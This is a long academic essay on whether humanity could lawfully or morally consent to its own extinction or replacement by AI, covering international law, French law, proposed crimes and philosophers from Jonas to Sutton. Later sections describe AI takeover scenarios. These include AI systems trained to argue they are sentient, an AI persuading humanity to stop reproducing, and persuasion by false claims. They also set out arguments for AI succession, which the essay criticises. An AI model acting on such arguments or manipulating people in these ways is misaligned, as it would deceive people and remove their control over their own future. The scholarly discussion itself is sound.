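If humanity freely chose to end itself, an opponent of that choice would need a rule that protects humanity against the wishes of its own members. The closest international text is UNESCO's 1997 declaration on future generations. Under Article 3, present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with due respect for the dignity of the human person, and no one may undermine the nature and form of human life.

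Unanimous consent would not satisfy Article 3, because the people consenting would be the same people it addresses, those now alive. But the declaration is not a treaty, its phrase "should strive" is aspirational, and no court can enforce it. The reference to dignity also makes it hard to read the article as permission to force anyone to have children. The declaration therefore gives governments a reason to care whether humanity continues, without giving any particular person a duty to continue it.

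Article 2 of the declaration is more useful for arguing against a transfer of control. It calls for efforts to ensure that future generations, like present ones, have full freedom of choice in their political, economic and social systems. Permanent government by AI would take that choice away from people who never agreed to it. Article 2 is only a recommendation, but it supports the view that a people cannot use up its right of self-determination in a single vote.

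The United Nations has since cited the declaration as part of the background to eight common principles on future generations, which its agencies use to agree on terms and values. A group of experts went further in the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023). They wrote that human rights law is not limited to people now alive, and presented their text as a clarification of existing law, based on treaties, national constitutions, and religious and Indigenous traditions. The experts cannot make law, and many governments would dispute parts of their account.

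Even if future generations do have such rights, it is difficult to turn them into a duty to create those generations. If a factory poisons a river today, the people who drink from it in 2100 will have a complaint. If nobody is born, there will be nobody whose water, schooling or freedom fell short. (Whether it is wrong to bring this about is a moral question, which the law of future generations does not answer.)

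### Laws that protect the human species

France has some of the strictest rules on the human species. Article 16-4 of its Civil Code, enacted in 1994, prohibits anyone from harming the integrity of the human species. It also prohibits eugenic practices that aim to organize the selection of people, and genetic changes intended to alter a person's descendants, with an exception for research on preventing and treating disease. In 2004 parliament added a ban on reproductive cloning to the article and created a category of "crimes against the human species" in the criminal code. Organized eugenics and reproductive cloning each carry up to thirty years in prison and a fine of 7.5 million euros.

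Consent does not override these rules, because Article 16-9 makes them a matter of public order, which people cannot set aside by contract. A woman who wanted to give birth to her own clone could not authorize a doctor to help her, even if everyone else in France approved. In this respect the rules resemble a peremptory norm, but they apply only in France, and parliament could repeal them. Repeal might face a constitutional objection, since the Constitutional Council held in 1994 that the integrity of the species was among the principles that help to secure human dignity.

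However, "integrity" in Article 16-4 concerns what human beings are like and how they come into existence, not how many there are. French law lets any adult choose sterilization after a four-month reflection period and sets no national limit on how many may do so. If every adult in France made that choice, the French population would die out without anyone committing a crime against the human species.

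The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, a binding treaty that about thirty European States have joined, takes the same approach. Article 13 allows doctors to alter the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of descendants. The patient's consent does not lift this limit, but the convention does not require anyone to have descendants.

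Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, proposed a similar ban for the whole world. They observed that people worry about themselves, their families and their communities, but rarely about the species. Their treaty would have required States to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with an embryo that had been cloned or intentionally given inheritable changes. They feared that genetically altered "posthumans" would see ordinary people as inferior and might enslave or kill them, or that ordinary people would attack first.

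The prospective parents' consent would have been irrelevant, because the danger was to everyone else. But Annas and colleagues objected mainly to scientists and companies making the decision alone, and thought humanity should make it through some representative body. Their proposal therefore leaves more room for collective consent than the French rules do. States never adopted the proposed treaty. In 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

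The fear of being replaced by superior successors applies to AI at least as well as to genetics, but the wording of these rules does not cover AI, since building an AI system does not require altering an embryo. The rules all protect the species from changes to its biology, so a succession plan that left human biology unchanged would not breach them.

### Postericide and omnicide

Two proposed crimes address human extinction directly. McKinnon argues for an international crime of "postericide", which she defines as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". As with drunk driving, a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone had died, only that the accused had created or worsened what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that could rapidly reduce the population or kill everyone within a short time. One of her examples is a company that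 cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, then goes bankrupt and stops, causing temperatures to rise sharply. She acknowledges that international criminal law currently has no such crime.

Replacement by killing would clearly qualify. Her test depends on the mechanism as well as the numbers, so a small population could be safe. She imagines a benevolent AI that manages human reproduction so well that a few people can sustain the species. If AI successors preserved ten thousand people in such conditions, humanity would not be near extinction in her sense, although reducing the population from eight billion might well have involved several other crimes.

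It is less clear whether consent would defeat a charge of postericide. The definition does not mention consent. But McKinnon justifies the crime by the damage that near extinction would do to people's security, and does not aim to prevent extinction as such. She doubts that international criminal law exists to protect human knowledge or the beauty of a continuing species. She also describes the guilty person as one who imposes an "impermissible" danger, so a defence lawyer could argue that a danger is permissible if everyone exposed to it has accepted it.

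Whether consent could excuse the crime depends on whose interest the prohibition protects. The philosopher Larry May, whom McKinnon discusses, thinks that crimes against humanity harm humanity as a group, much as an attack on a club's members harms the club. That would be a good reason to disregard individual consent. But he also thinks the perpetrator must choose victims for belonging to some smaller group, such as a religion, and a danger to the whole species would not meet this condition. McKinnon drops the idea of harm to humanity as a group and relies partly on Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who think widespread violations of individual rights are enough. This makes it easier to fit postericide into international law, but harder to maintain that it is a crime if everyone consents, since people can sometimes waive their individual rights.

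McKinnon's other basis is the work of the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who sees criminal law as a way for members of a community to hold one another to account. She applies this to humanity and allows two versions. In one, people now alive answer to future people, who cannot release them. In the other, they answer to each other, and a unanimous release is imaginable, but it would fail in practice because children also belong to the community and cannot agree.

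McKinnon describes mass refusal to have children as a possible cause of near extinction, and people who campaign for it act intentionally, so her definition of postericide, as worded, seems to cover the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. She clearly does not want that result, because she thinks that ordinary people going about their lives do no wrong and that probably only States and other large organizations could commit the crime. But a State that spent billions persuading people to remain childless would be a large organization acting intentionally. A treaty on postericide would need an express exception for free reproductive choice, and its drafters would have to decide whether the exception also covered official persuasion.

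The philosopher Émile Torres has proposed a crime of omnicide, meaning the intentional destruction of humanity. Torres considers it distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and wants a separate convention because new technologies may soon allow a small group to kill everyone. The crime would fill a gap in the Genocide Convention, which protects only four kinds of group. It is narrower than postericide because it requires intent, so a merely reckless company would not be guilty. As with murder, nothing in the basic definition makes consent relevant. "Destruction" suggests something that one person does to others, so people who merely had no children would probably fall outside the definition.

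Neither crime exists, and if States created them, nobody could be convicted of earlier conduct. McKinnon leaves open whether States should create them. A new offence might weaken an already fragile system, or lead powerful offenders to conceal their conduct. In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, she doubted that a real criminal offence was "the real prize". She thinks the concept could be valuable even without many trials, as the concept of genocide has been, because it expresses what people will not tolerate.

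### Whether States must already reduce the risk

Two recent arguments about AI rely on existing law instead. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) claim that States already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law, but treaties and courts have also applied it to public health, and Druzin and his co-authors regard it as a general principle of international law.

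They then combine it with the right to life, which obliges States to prevent deaths as well as not to cause them. The United Nations Human Rights Committee interprets this as a duty to respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats, even if those threats never materialize. The threat need not come from humans, since the European Court has applied the duty to natural disasters. States would therefore have to assess the risks of AI and then license and supervise its developers. The duty binds only States, so it would reach companies through national regulation.

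The argument is plausible, but each half has a weakness. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a general principle of international law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life can cover a threat ten or fifteen years away, citing a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia over rising seas. The Human Rights Committee did consider that threat in 2022 and upheld the complaint under other rights, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on superintelligent AI.

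If the duty exists, a popular vote would not remove it. Druzin and colleagues argue that no scientific or military goal could be proportionate to human extinction, so a government could not justify the risk by the benefits voters had been promised. The law treats risks that people take with their own lives differently. In *Bone v. France* (2005), the European Court rejected a complaint about the death of a teenager who got off a train on the wrong side and was hit by a train while crossing the tracks. The right to life does not guarantee absolute safety to people who expose themselves to danger. But a person who crosses a railway line risks mainly his own life, whereas nobody can accept the risk of extinction for herself alone. The State would still have to protect anyone who objected and any child too young to decide.

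The duty would not extend to voluntary childlessness, which takes nobody's life. It might not prevent a peaceful transfer of control either. Druzin and colleagues compare four outcomes, depending on whether people can control a very powerful AI system and whether its behaviour serves human interests. They describe a system that people cannot control but that improves human welfare as far from ideal, though not catastrophic. Unless such a system is likely to become dangerous, the right to life offers little basis for opposing it, and self-determination remains the better objection.

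In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue more broadly that States must protect human beings from AI as individuals, as members of communities and "as a species". They make this argument before turning to their main subject, whether the law could require an off-switch in AI systems that it recognized as persons. In support, they cite the rights to life and security in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the covenant on civil and political rights, the peremptory prohibition of genocide, and *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), in which the European Court set out when the police must protect someone from a known threat.

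These sources support the first two parts of the claim better than the third. The Declaration and the covenant give rights to each person, and the Genocide Convention protects four kinds of group. In *Osman*, a schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The Court required States to take reasonable measures against a real and immediate risk to an identified person, but found that Britain had not violated the right to life. That duty is narrower than the "absolute right" to protection from AI harms that Alexander and Simon describe. A State that protected every individual would also protect the species, but only for as long as there were individuals to protect.

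Alexander and Simon also write that no State may revoke the fundamental rights of natural persons, unlike those of a company, which the State creates and can dissolve. On that view, a government could not cancel its people's protection by a vote or a treaty. The people themselves might still be able to accept a risk, because waiving one's own right is different from revoking someone else's. If the species had a right of its own, consent could matter only if somebody were entitled to waive that right, and none of the texts Alexander and Simon cite specifies who that would be.

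Their off-switch may protect people more than the claim about the species does. It would suspend an AI system reversibly and store its state rather than destroy it, which they compare to quarantine or detention before trial. A people that handed much of its government to AI systems but kept a working switch would have delegated power that it could still take back.

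## Moral arguments over humanity's right to end itself

The law would let people end humanity by choosing not to have children, but that does not make the choice right. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that humanity has no right to end itself, whatever its members want. Other philosophers think that if everyone agreed and nobody suffered, the end of humanity would wrong no one. This disagreement matters to the law because a rule that consent cannot lift is easier to defend if there is a moral reason for it.

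### Jonas on the duty to exist

Jonas set out his view in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979. He was worried about nuclear war and, even more, about the slow damage that everyday technology does to the planet. He accepted that an individual may in some circumstances have a right to commit suicide, but he denied that humanity ever has one. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

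1. Human beings are the only creatures known to be capable of moral responsibility.
2. It is good in itself that such creatures exist, and whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
3. Humanity therefore has an unconditional duty to exist, which differs from any duty a particular person has to stay alive.
4. The people alive at any one time cannot release humanity from this duty.
5. No generation or leader may therefore end humanity or gamble with its existence.

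In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) called the existence of humanity "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". Every duty needs someone who can have duties, so he thought keeping such beings in existence must come before everything else.

This argument moves too quickly. Borrowers must repay their debts, but nobody has to ensure that there will always be borrowers. Similarly, if there were no people, there would be no duties to fail in. In *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, Tiarsmith (2013) replies that nobody can consistently treat a moral principle as supreme while not caring whether it survives. This reply is persuasive if morality is something valuable that people bring into the world, but less so if morality is mainly a set of limits on how people may treat one another, since it doesn't matter whether those limits survive once there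 is no one left to mistreat.

One of Tiarsmith's own examples supports the second view. Jonas once argued that economic life depends on people having offspring to provide for, so an economy must not destroy its own future. Tiarsmith imagines twenty male sailors shipwrecked on an island, who could own property and trade with each other even though they would never have children. The last generation of a childless humanity would be in much the same position, and its members would still owe each other honesty and care.

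The claim that humanity's existence is good in itself is the hardest to defend. Jonas admitted that Kant's test of morality could not establish it. Kant asked whether a person could, without contradiction, will that everybody act on the same principle, and Jonas saw no contradiction in the idea of humanity coming to an end. He concluded that the duty to keep humanity in existence needed a basis in metaphysics, meaning an account of what exists and whether it has value. In 1972 he wrote that he was stuck at this point because modern science had taught people to see nature as having no values.

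By 1979 Jonas thought that living things provided the answer. Even the simplest organism takes in food to stay alive, and he saw this as evidence of purpose in nature. According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he regarded this purpose as an absolute preference for existence over nonexistence. He argued that if nature contains values, people can derive what they ought to do from facts about nature. Most readers have valued the book for its concern with future generations and the environment, but Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, traces that concern to the metaphysical question of why human beings should exist at all.

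Critics answer that an organism's struggle to survive does not show that it ought to survive, since a malaria parasite struggles too. Tiarsmith, citing the philosopher Vittorio Hösle, adds that nature makes good and evil actions equally possible, so people cannot tell which is which from nature alone. Tiarsmith concludes that Jonas's argument fails, but later in the dissertation defends the duty on other grounds.

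Jonas wrote that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness permanently outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. The claim that life is mostly suffering therefore does not refute his view, but his view would oblige humanity to continue in conditions that hardly anybody would choose.

### Who would break the duty?

If each person may choose to die or to have no children, it is not obvious who does wrong when everyone makes that choice. Jonas thought that humanity has a duty to reproduce but that not every individual does. This works as long as enough people have children, but when too few do, somebody would have to take on the duty, and Jonas gives no way of deciding who.

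Jonas addressed his principle to governments. One version reads, "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He said it applies to public policy because private conduct does not have effects on that scale. On this reading, a couple who decide against having children do not violate the principle, but a State that spent its budget on phasing out its population would.

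Jonas modeled this kind of responsibility on parents, who are responsible for a child by nature, and statesmen, who choose to take on responsibility for a people. Neither may treat the lives in their care as theirs to dispose of, an idea close to the fiduciary theory of peremptory norms. Jonas thought a statesman might risk his nation's survival in a desperate war, but that no one may risk the survival of humanity.

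He also rejected the appeal to consent. He argued in the book that the people of the future cannot agree to their own nonexistence, and that nobody may presume they would. Even if such consent could be attributed to them, it would have to be refused. He was equally doubtful about elected governments, because "the non-existent has no lobby" and these governments answer only to people who are alive.

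Jonas kept this argument separate from arguments based on the rights of the unborn. In a passage that appears in *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations* (Harper's, 2007), he explained that later people can accuse us of spoiling the world they live in, because they will exist in any case. They can hold only their own parents responsible for their existence. If no one is born, there will be no accuser, so he needed metaphysics to explain what would be wrong with that.

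### The case that nobody would be wronged

Philosophers who reject Jonas's metaphysics usually begin by arguing that if everyone consented, nobody could complain of being wronged. The legal version of this unanimity argument fails because criminal law protects more than the person directly affected. The moral version's final premise is that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, which many people find easier to accept than its legal counterpart.

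Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, gives the most careful version of this argument. She works within the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and the reasons for rejecting a principle must be those of individual people. She examines four possible objections to extinction:

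- it would prevent millions of people from being born;
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilization;
- it would cause existing people pain or death;
- it would cause them psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two objections, which concern harm to living people. She argues that a person who will never exist has no point of view from which to reject anything, and that no individual can complain about the loss of civilization in itself. She concludes that a way of ending humanity would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the living.

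Feinberg similarly thought that future people will have rights once they exist, but that they have no interest in coming into existence and so no right to it. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson reached the same conclusion from a form of utilitarianism in 1967. He held that the duty to make people happy does not require creating more happy people, so there is no obligation to keep the species going.

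James Lenman, in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), considered whether it matters when humanity ends. Since nothing lasts forever, the choice is only between sooner and later. Viewing history from outside, he found it hard to say why later should be better, especially for someone who does not think that more people make the world better. He also denied that human history has a natural plot that an early ending would cut short. People do have reasons to care, but these come from their own place in time, with children they love and work they hope others will continue.

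Lenman's view conflicts with what some philosophers call the unfinished business argument, which holds that extinction would be bad because it would leave great projects incomplete, such as a full scientific theory of the universe. His position seems right about history in general. Someone halfway through developing a cure for malaria could object that extinction would ruin their plan, but that objection belongs to a living person, who could withdraw it.

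### Benatar's stronger claim

The South African philosopher David Benatar argues that ending procreation would be good as well as permissible. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he claims that pleasure and pain are asymmetrical.

| | If a person exists | If that person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody misses it |

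Benatar argues that when someone never exists, the absence of pain is good but the absence of pleasure is not bad. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people whose lives go well. He thinks this asymmetry between pain and pleasure explains why many people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly, but not wrong to decline to have a happy one.

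Critics object that he treats the two absences differently without good reason. If the absence of pleasure is not bad when no one exists to miss it, the absence of pain is hardly good when no one exists to be spared it. The common judgment may also have a simpler explanation, which is that people have a duty not to cause suffering but no duty to create happiness. That explanation does not imply that every birth is a harm.

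Benatar's conclusion does not support replacing humanity by killing people. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports that Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people die out by not having children. Because the last generation might be miserable, Benatar suggests that some people could be justified in having children so that the population shrinks in stages. Most others who favour extinction also insist that it be voluntary. Torres mentions an exception, the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for activists to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases for the sake of the environment.

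Other arguments for extinction depend on how bad the world happens to be. Torres cites evidence including about 712 million people in extreme poverty, 280 million with depression and 50 million in modern slavery. An anonymous reviewer of the article pointed out that the number of people who are well off may be growing too. Torres answers that suffering counts for more than happiness. Even if that is true, the figures seem to be a better reason to reduce poverty and slavery than to end humanity, at least while people can still reduce them.

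### Why the living need a future

The argument that nobody would be wronged assumes that the living could agree to extinction without suffering for it. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler doubts this. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that everyone becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early, yet Scheffler thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do. Starting research that needs fifty years would make little sense, and even music and scholarship might come to seem pointless. He concludes that people's confidence in the value of their own lives depends on strangers who are not yet born.

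In a later book, which Torres quotes, he adds that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. It would be odd, for example, to love choral singing and not care at all whether anyone will sing in a hundred years.

Scheffler's claim is partly a prediction about psychology that no experiment can test. People who had chosen to be the last generation might also react differently from people who had unexpectedly become infertile. But the prediction is plausible enough that anyone asking people to consent to extinction should tell them about it. They would be agreeing to a childless old age and to the possibility that their remaining decades would feel empty.

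Scheffler's view gives the living a strong reason to refuse, but it only partly answers the unanimity argument because it leaves the decision with them. They could understand what they would lose and still accept that loss.

### Lives that would never begin

Some philosophers think the unborn matter even though they cannot complain. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and their descendants could continue for a very long time.

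The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity survived for another 10 million years. He assumed a population of about 5 billion and lifetimes of 100 years, 100,000 of which fit into that period. Estimates that include simulated people living on computers across the universe reach 10<sup>58</sup>. If each life adds value to the world, extinction would be such a large loss that the present population's wishes would hardly matter in comparison.

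Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, try to include the unborn in contractualist theories like Finneron-Burns's. She assumes that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be born. They argue that her contractualism does not require this assumption, and that a contractualist could recognize an "existential" claim to be born. If so, humanity's agreement to end itself would leave out most of the people with a stake in the decision.

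Moral claims on behalf of possible people are hard to limit. Every couple who use contraception leave some possible child unborn, and nobody thinks they owe that child a justification. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A government that agreed with him would have a reason to compel births, which human rights law forbids.

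In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as a language or a species may be, and that this gives people a reason to preserve it. His argument does not depend on the claims of possible future people. But a reason to preserve something valuable can be weaker than a duty, and it is not obvious that this reason overrides the freedom of everyone alive.

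### Making way for AI successors

Whether a successor makes the end of humanity acceptable depends first on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers use the word in many ways without clear agreement. Nick Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include AI. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants of comparable moral status as "human", even if they are not biological. On either definition, AI systems could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. As Torres points out, two people who agree that humanity must survive may therefore want opposite things, and so might two voters who gave the same answer in a referendum.

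The American philosopher Derek Shiller made the best-known academic case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He begins from the principle that if people can give future generations a much better world by making a fairly small sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do so. He thinks it plausible that people will be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose. Such beings could have much better lives than humans do. He concludes that, because the planet's resources are limited, people should arrange their own extinction and leave those resources to their artificial successors.

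Shiller's principle rules out most ways of replacing humanity, because it requires that the living lose little, and killing them would violate that condition. It fits voluntary childlessness best. The principle also reverses the argument from lost future lives. If the number of good future lives matters, and not whose they are, then a philosopher who condemns childlessness for the sake of trillions of future people should welcome it when the successors would be happier or more numerous.

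The moral case for replacement depends on whether the successors would have experiences. If they did not, replacement would leave a world full of activity in which nothing was good or bad for anyone. Asking the systems would not settle the question. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional story in which robots gain legal rights after a public debate about whether they are sentient. Many of the robots argue passionately that they are, but their makers had trained or asked them to. People then lose their economic and political power, solar panels replace farmland, and most of humanity starves, although no one intended it. The story is not evidence of what will happen, but it shows how a mistake about whether the successors have experiences could become irreversible.

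A supporter might answer that a good chance that the successors would have experiences is enough. Suppose that successors with experiences would make the future ten times as good as humanity would. If we multiply value by probability, replacement has the higher expected value once the chance exceeds 10 per cent. Someone who followed this calculation would replace humanity at 11 per cent, despite an 89 per cent chance that nobody would be there to benefit. Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's existence is most convincing here, and a person could accept it for this case without accepting his account of nature.

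His wider argument is harder to apply to AI. If machines could take moral responsibility, morality would no longer depend on human beings alone, and replacing them might not destroy what Jonas wanted to protect. He would probably have disagreed, since he argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that a machine with feedback, such as a torpedo that steers towards its target, has no purposes of its own because, unlike an organism, it needs nothing. But he was writing about much simpler machines, and a defender of AI could say that his argument describes how life began, not what responsibility requires.

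Other people object to replacement because they value humanity in particular. Frick's and Scheffler's arguments both allow this. AI successors might continue mathematics, but Scheffler's list of what extinction would destroy also includes intimate friendship, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a more basic loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought that humans could reasonably side with humans even without a neutral argument for doing so. Shiller's supporters can call this favouritism, and perhaps it is, but people are not usually expected to give up their children's future because other children would be happier.

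Even if Shiller is right about which outcome is better, it does not follow that anyone may impose it. A family who would be happier in your house has no right to move in if you object. Utilitarians may say that such rights matter only because respecting them usually leads to good results, but most people think they also matter apart from their results. Benatar regards human extinction as an improvement, yet he still rejects killing anyone to bring it about.

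### Sutton and the claim that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to take over from humanity and should not resist it. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single authority speaks for humanity or settles how the world should run. He also said that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He therefore considers succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, inevitable.

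Sutton sees this as part of a long history in which the universe produced stars, then life, and now beings that other beings have designed. He told Patel that people can choose to regard such successors as their offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified by them.

Sutton's argument is mainly a prediction. Even if it is correct, people may resist what they cannot ultimately prevent, as they do with death, and delay could greatly benefit those who live in the meantime. The comparison with offspring is also imperfect, because children do not normally push their parents out of existence, and parents who expect to die before their children have not agreed to die for them. If Sutton's first premise is right and nobody speaks for humanity, then nobody can accept succession on its behalf, which undermines any attempt to base succession on humanity's consent.

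### Extinction caused by superintelligence

Torres compares how philosophers would judge human extinction caused by a superintelligent AI system. The comparison rests on the distinction between going extinct and being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process of going extinct matters, so extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. Further-loss views also count the value the world would lose afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without people, although nearly all of them agree that killing people is bad.

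Torres describes two ways the system might end humanity. It could attack with drones or engineered diseases, or it could persuade everyone that Benatar is right, in which case humanity would die out over about 120 years.

| View | If AI kills everyone | If AI persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the deaths and suffering | Not bad, if people chose freely and did not suffer |
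| Further-loss | Very bad, and the lost future may be far worse than the deaths | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Killing is very bad, though the world is better once it is over | Good |

These verdicts assume that the AI system has no moral value. If it did, some people with further-loss views would still consider the killing a terrible crime, but not the end of everything they care about. Torres, who broadly holds an equivalence view, stresses that this view gives no comfort about the first scenario. The violent death of more than eight billion people is worse than anyone can properly imagine, and knowing that no one would survive might add a despair that ordinary disasters do not cause.

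In the second scenario, Torres assumes that the system offers good arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can persuade people with false claims, so worldwide agreement would not prove that the arguments had been good. Someone who holds an equivalence view should want to know how the system persuaded people before deciding that nothing bad had happened.

### From moral arguments to a legal rule

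Jonas's argument would justify a rule that no consent can lift, and it would apply to every test case in which a government set out to end humanity. However, the rule would have to bind people who do not share his view of nature. States can accept a norm without agreeing on the reasons for it, as they have with the ban on genocide, but his metaphysics alone will not convince anyone who thinks morality exists for the sake of people.

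The appeal to lost future lives would also make the consent of the living insufficient. But it is a poor basis for a legal rule, because it could be used to defend forced births or, if AI successors were expected to add more good lives, replacement. Scheffler's argument supports a higher standard of consent, under which people would need to know what a world without successors would be like and have time to change their minds. Benatar's and Shiller's arguments also require consent, unless a good outcome is enough to justify imposing it.

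A contractualist can defend a rule against replacement by killing that makes no exception for consent, without claiming that humanity has a duty to exist. Finneron-Burns objects only to involuntary harms, which may suggest that contractualism demands only better consent, but Scanlon's test applies to general principles, and a principle has to work for everyone who must live under it. If governments could kill any adult who had signed a form, officials might forge signatures, misread hesitation or put pressure on the poor, and the people endangered could reasonably reject the principle. A strict ban would place a much smaller burden on adults who wanted to die, since it need not rule out assisted dying.

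The same test gives a different result for voluntary childlessness. A principle that lets adults decide whether to have children puts nobody at risk of being killed, while banning childlessness would force pregnancy on people who refused it. The remaining objections are to deception and pressure, which better consent would remove.

Permanent transfer of control is closer to killing in this respect, because people would still be born, and on Jonas's account they could accuse the generation that gave up control. A defender of the transfer might reply that people born under AI rule would not otherwise have existed, since a different history produces different people, and so have no complaint if their lives are worth living. But the same reply would excuse a generation that introduced hereditary slavery. However well the original vote was conducted, people born after it could not have agreed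 to the transfer, so the moral argument supports a rule against making it irrevocable.
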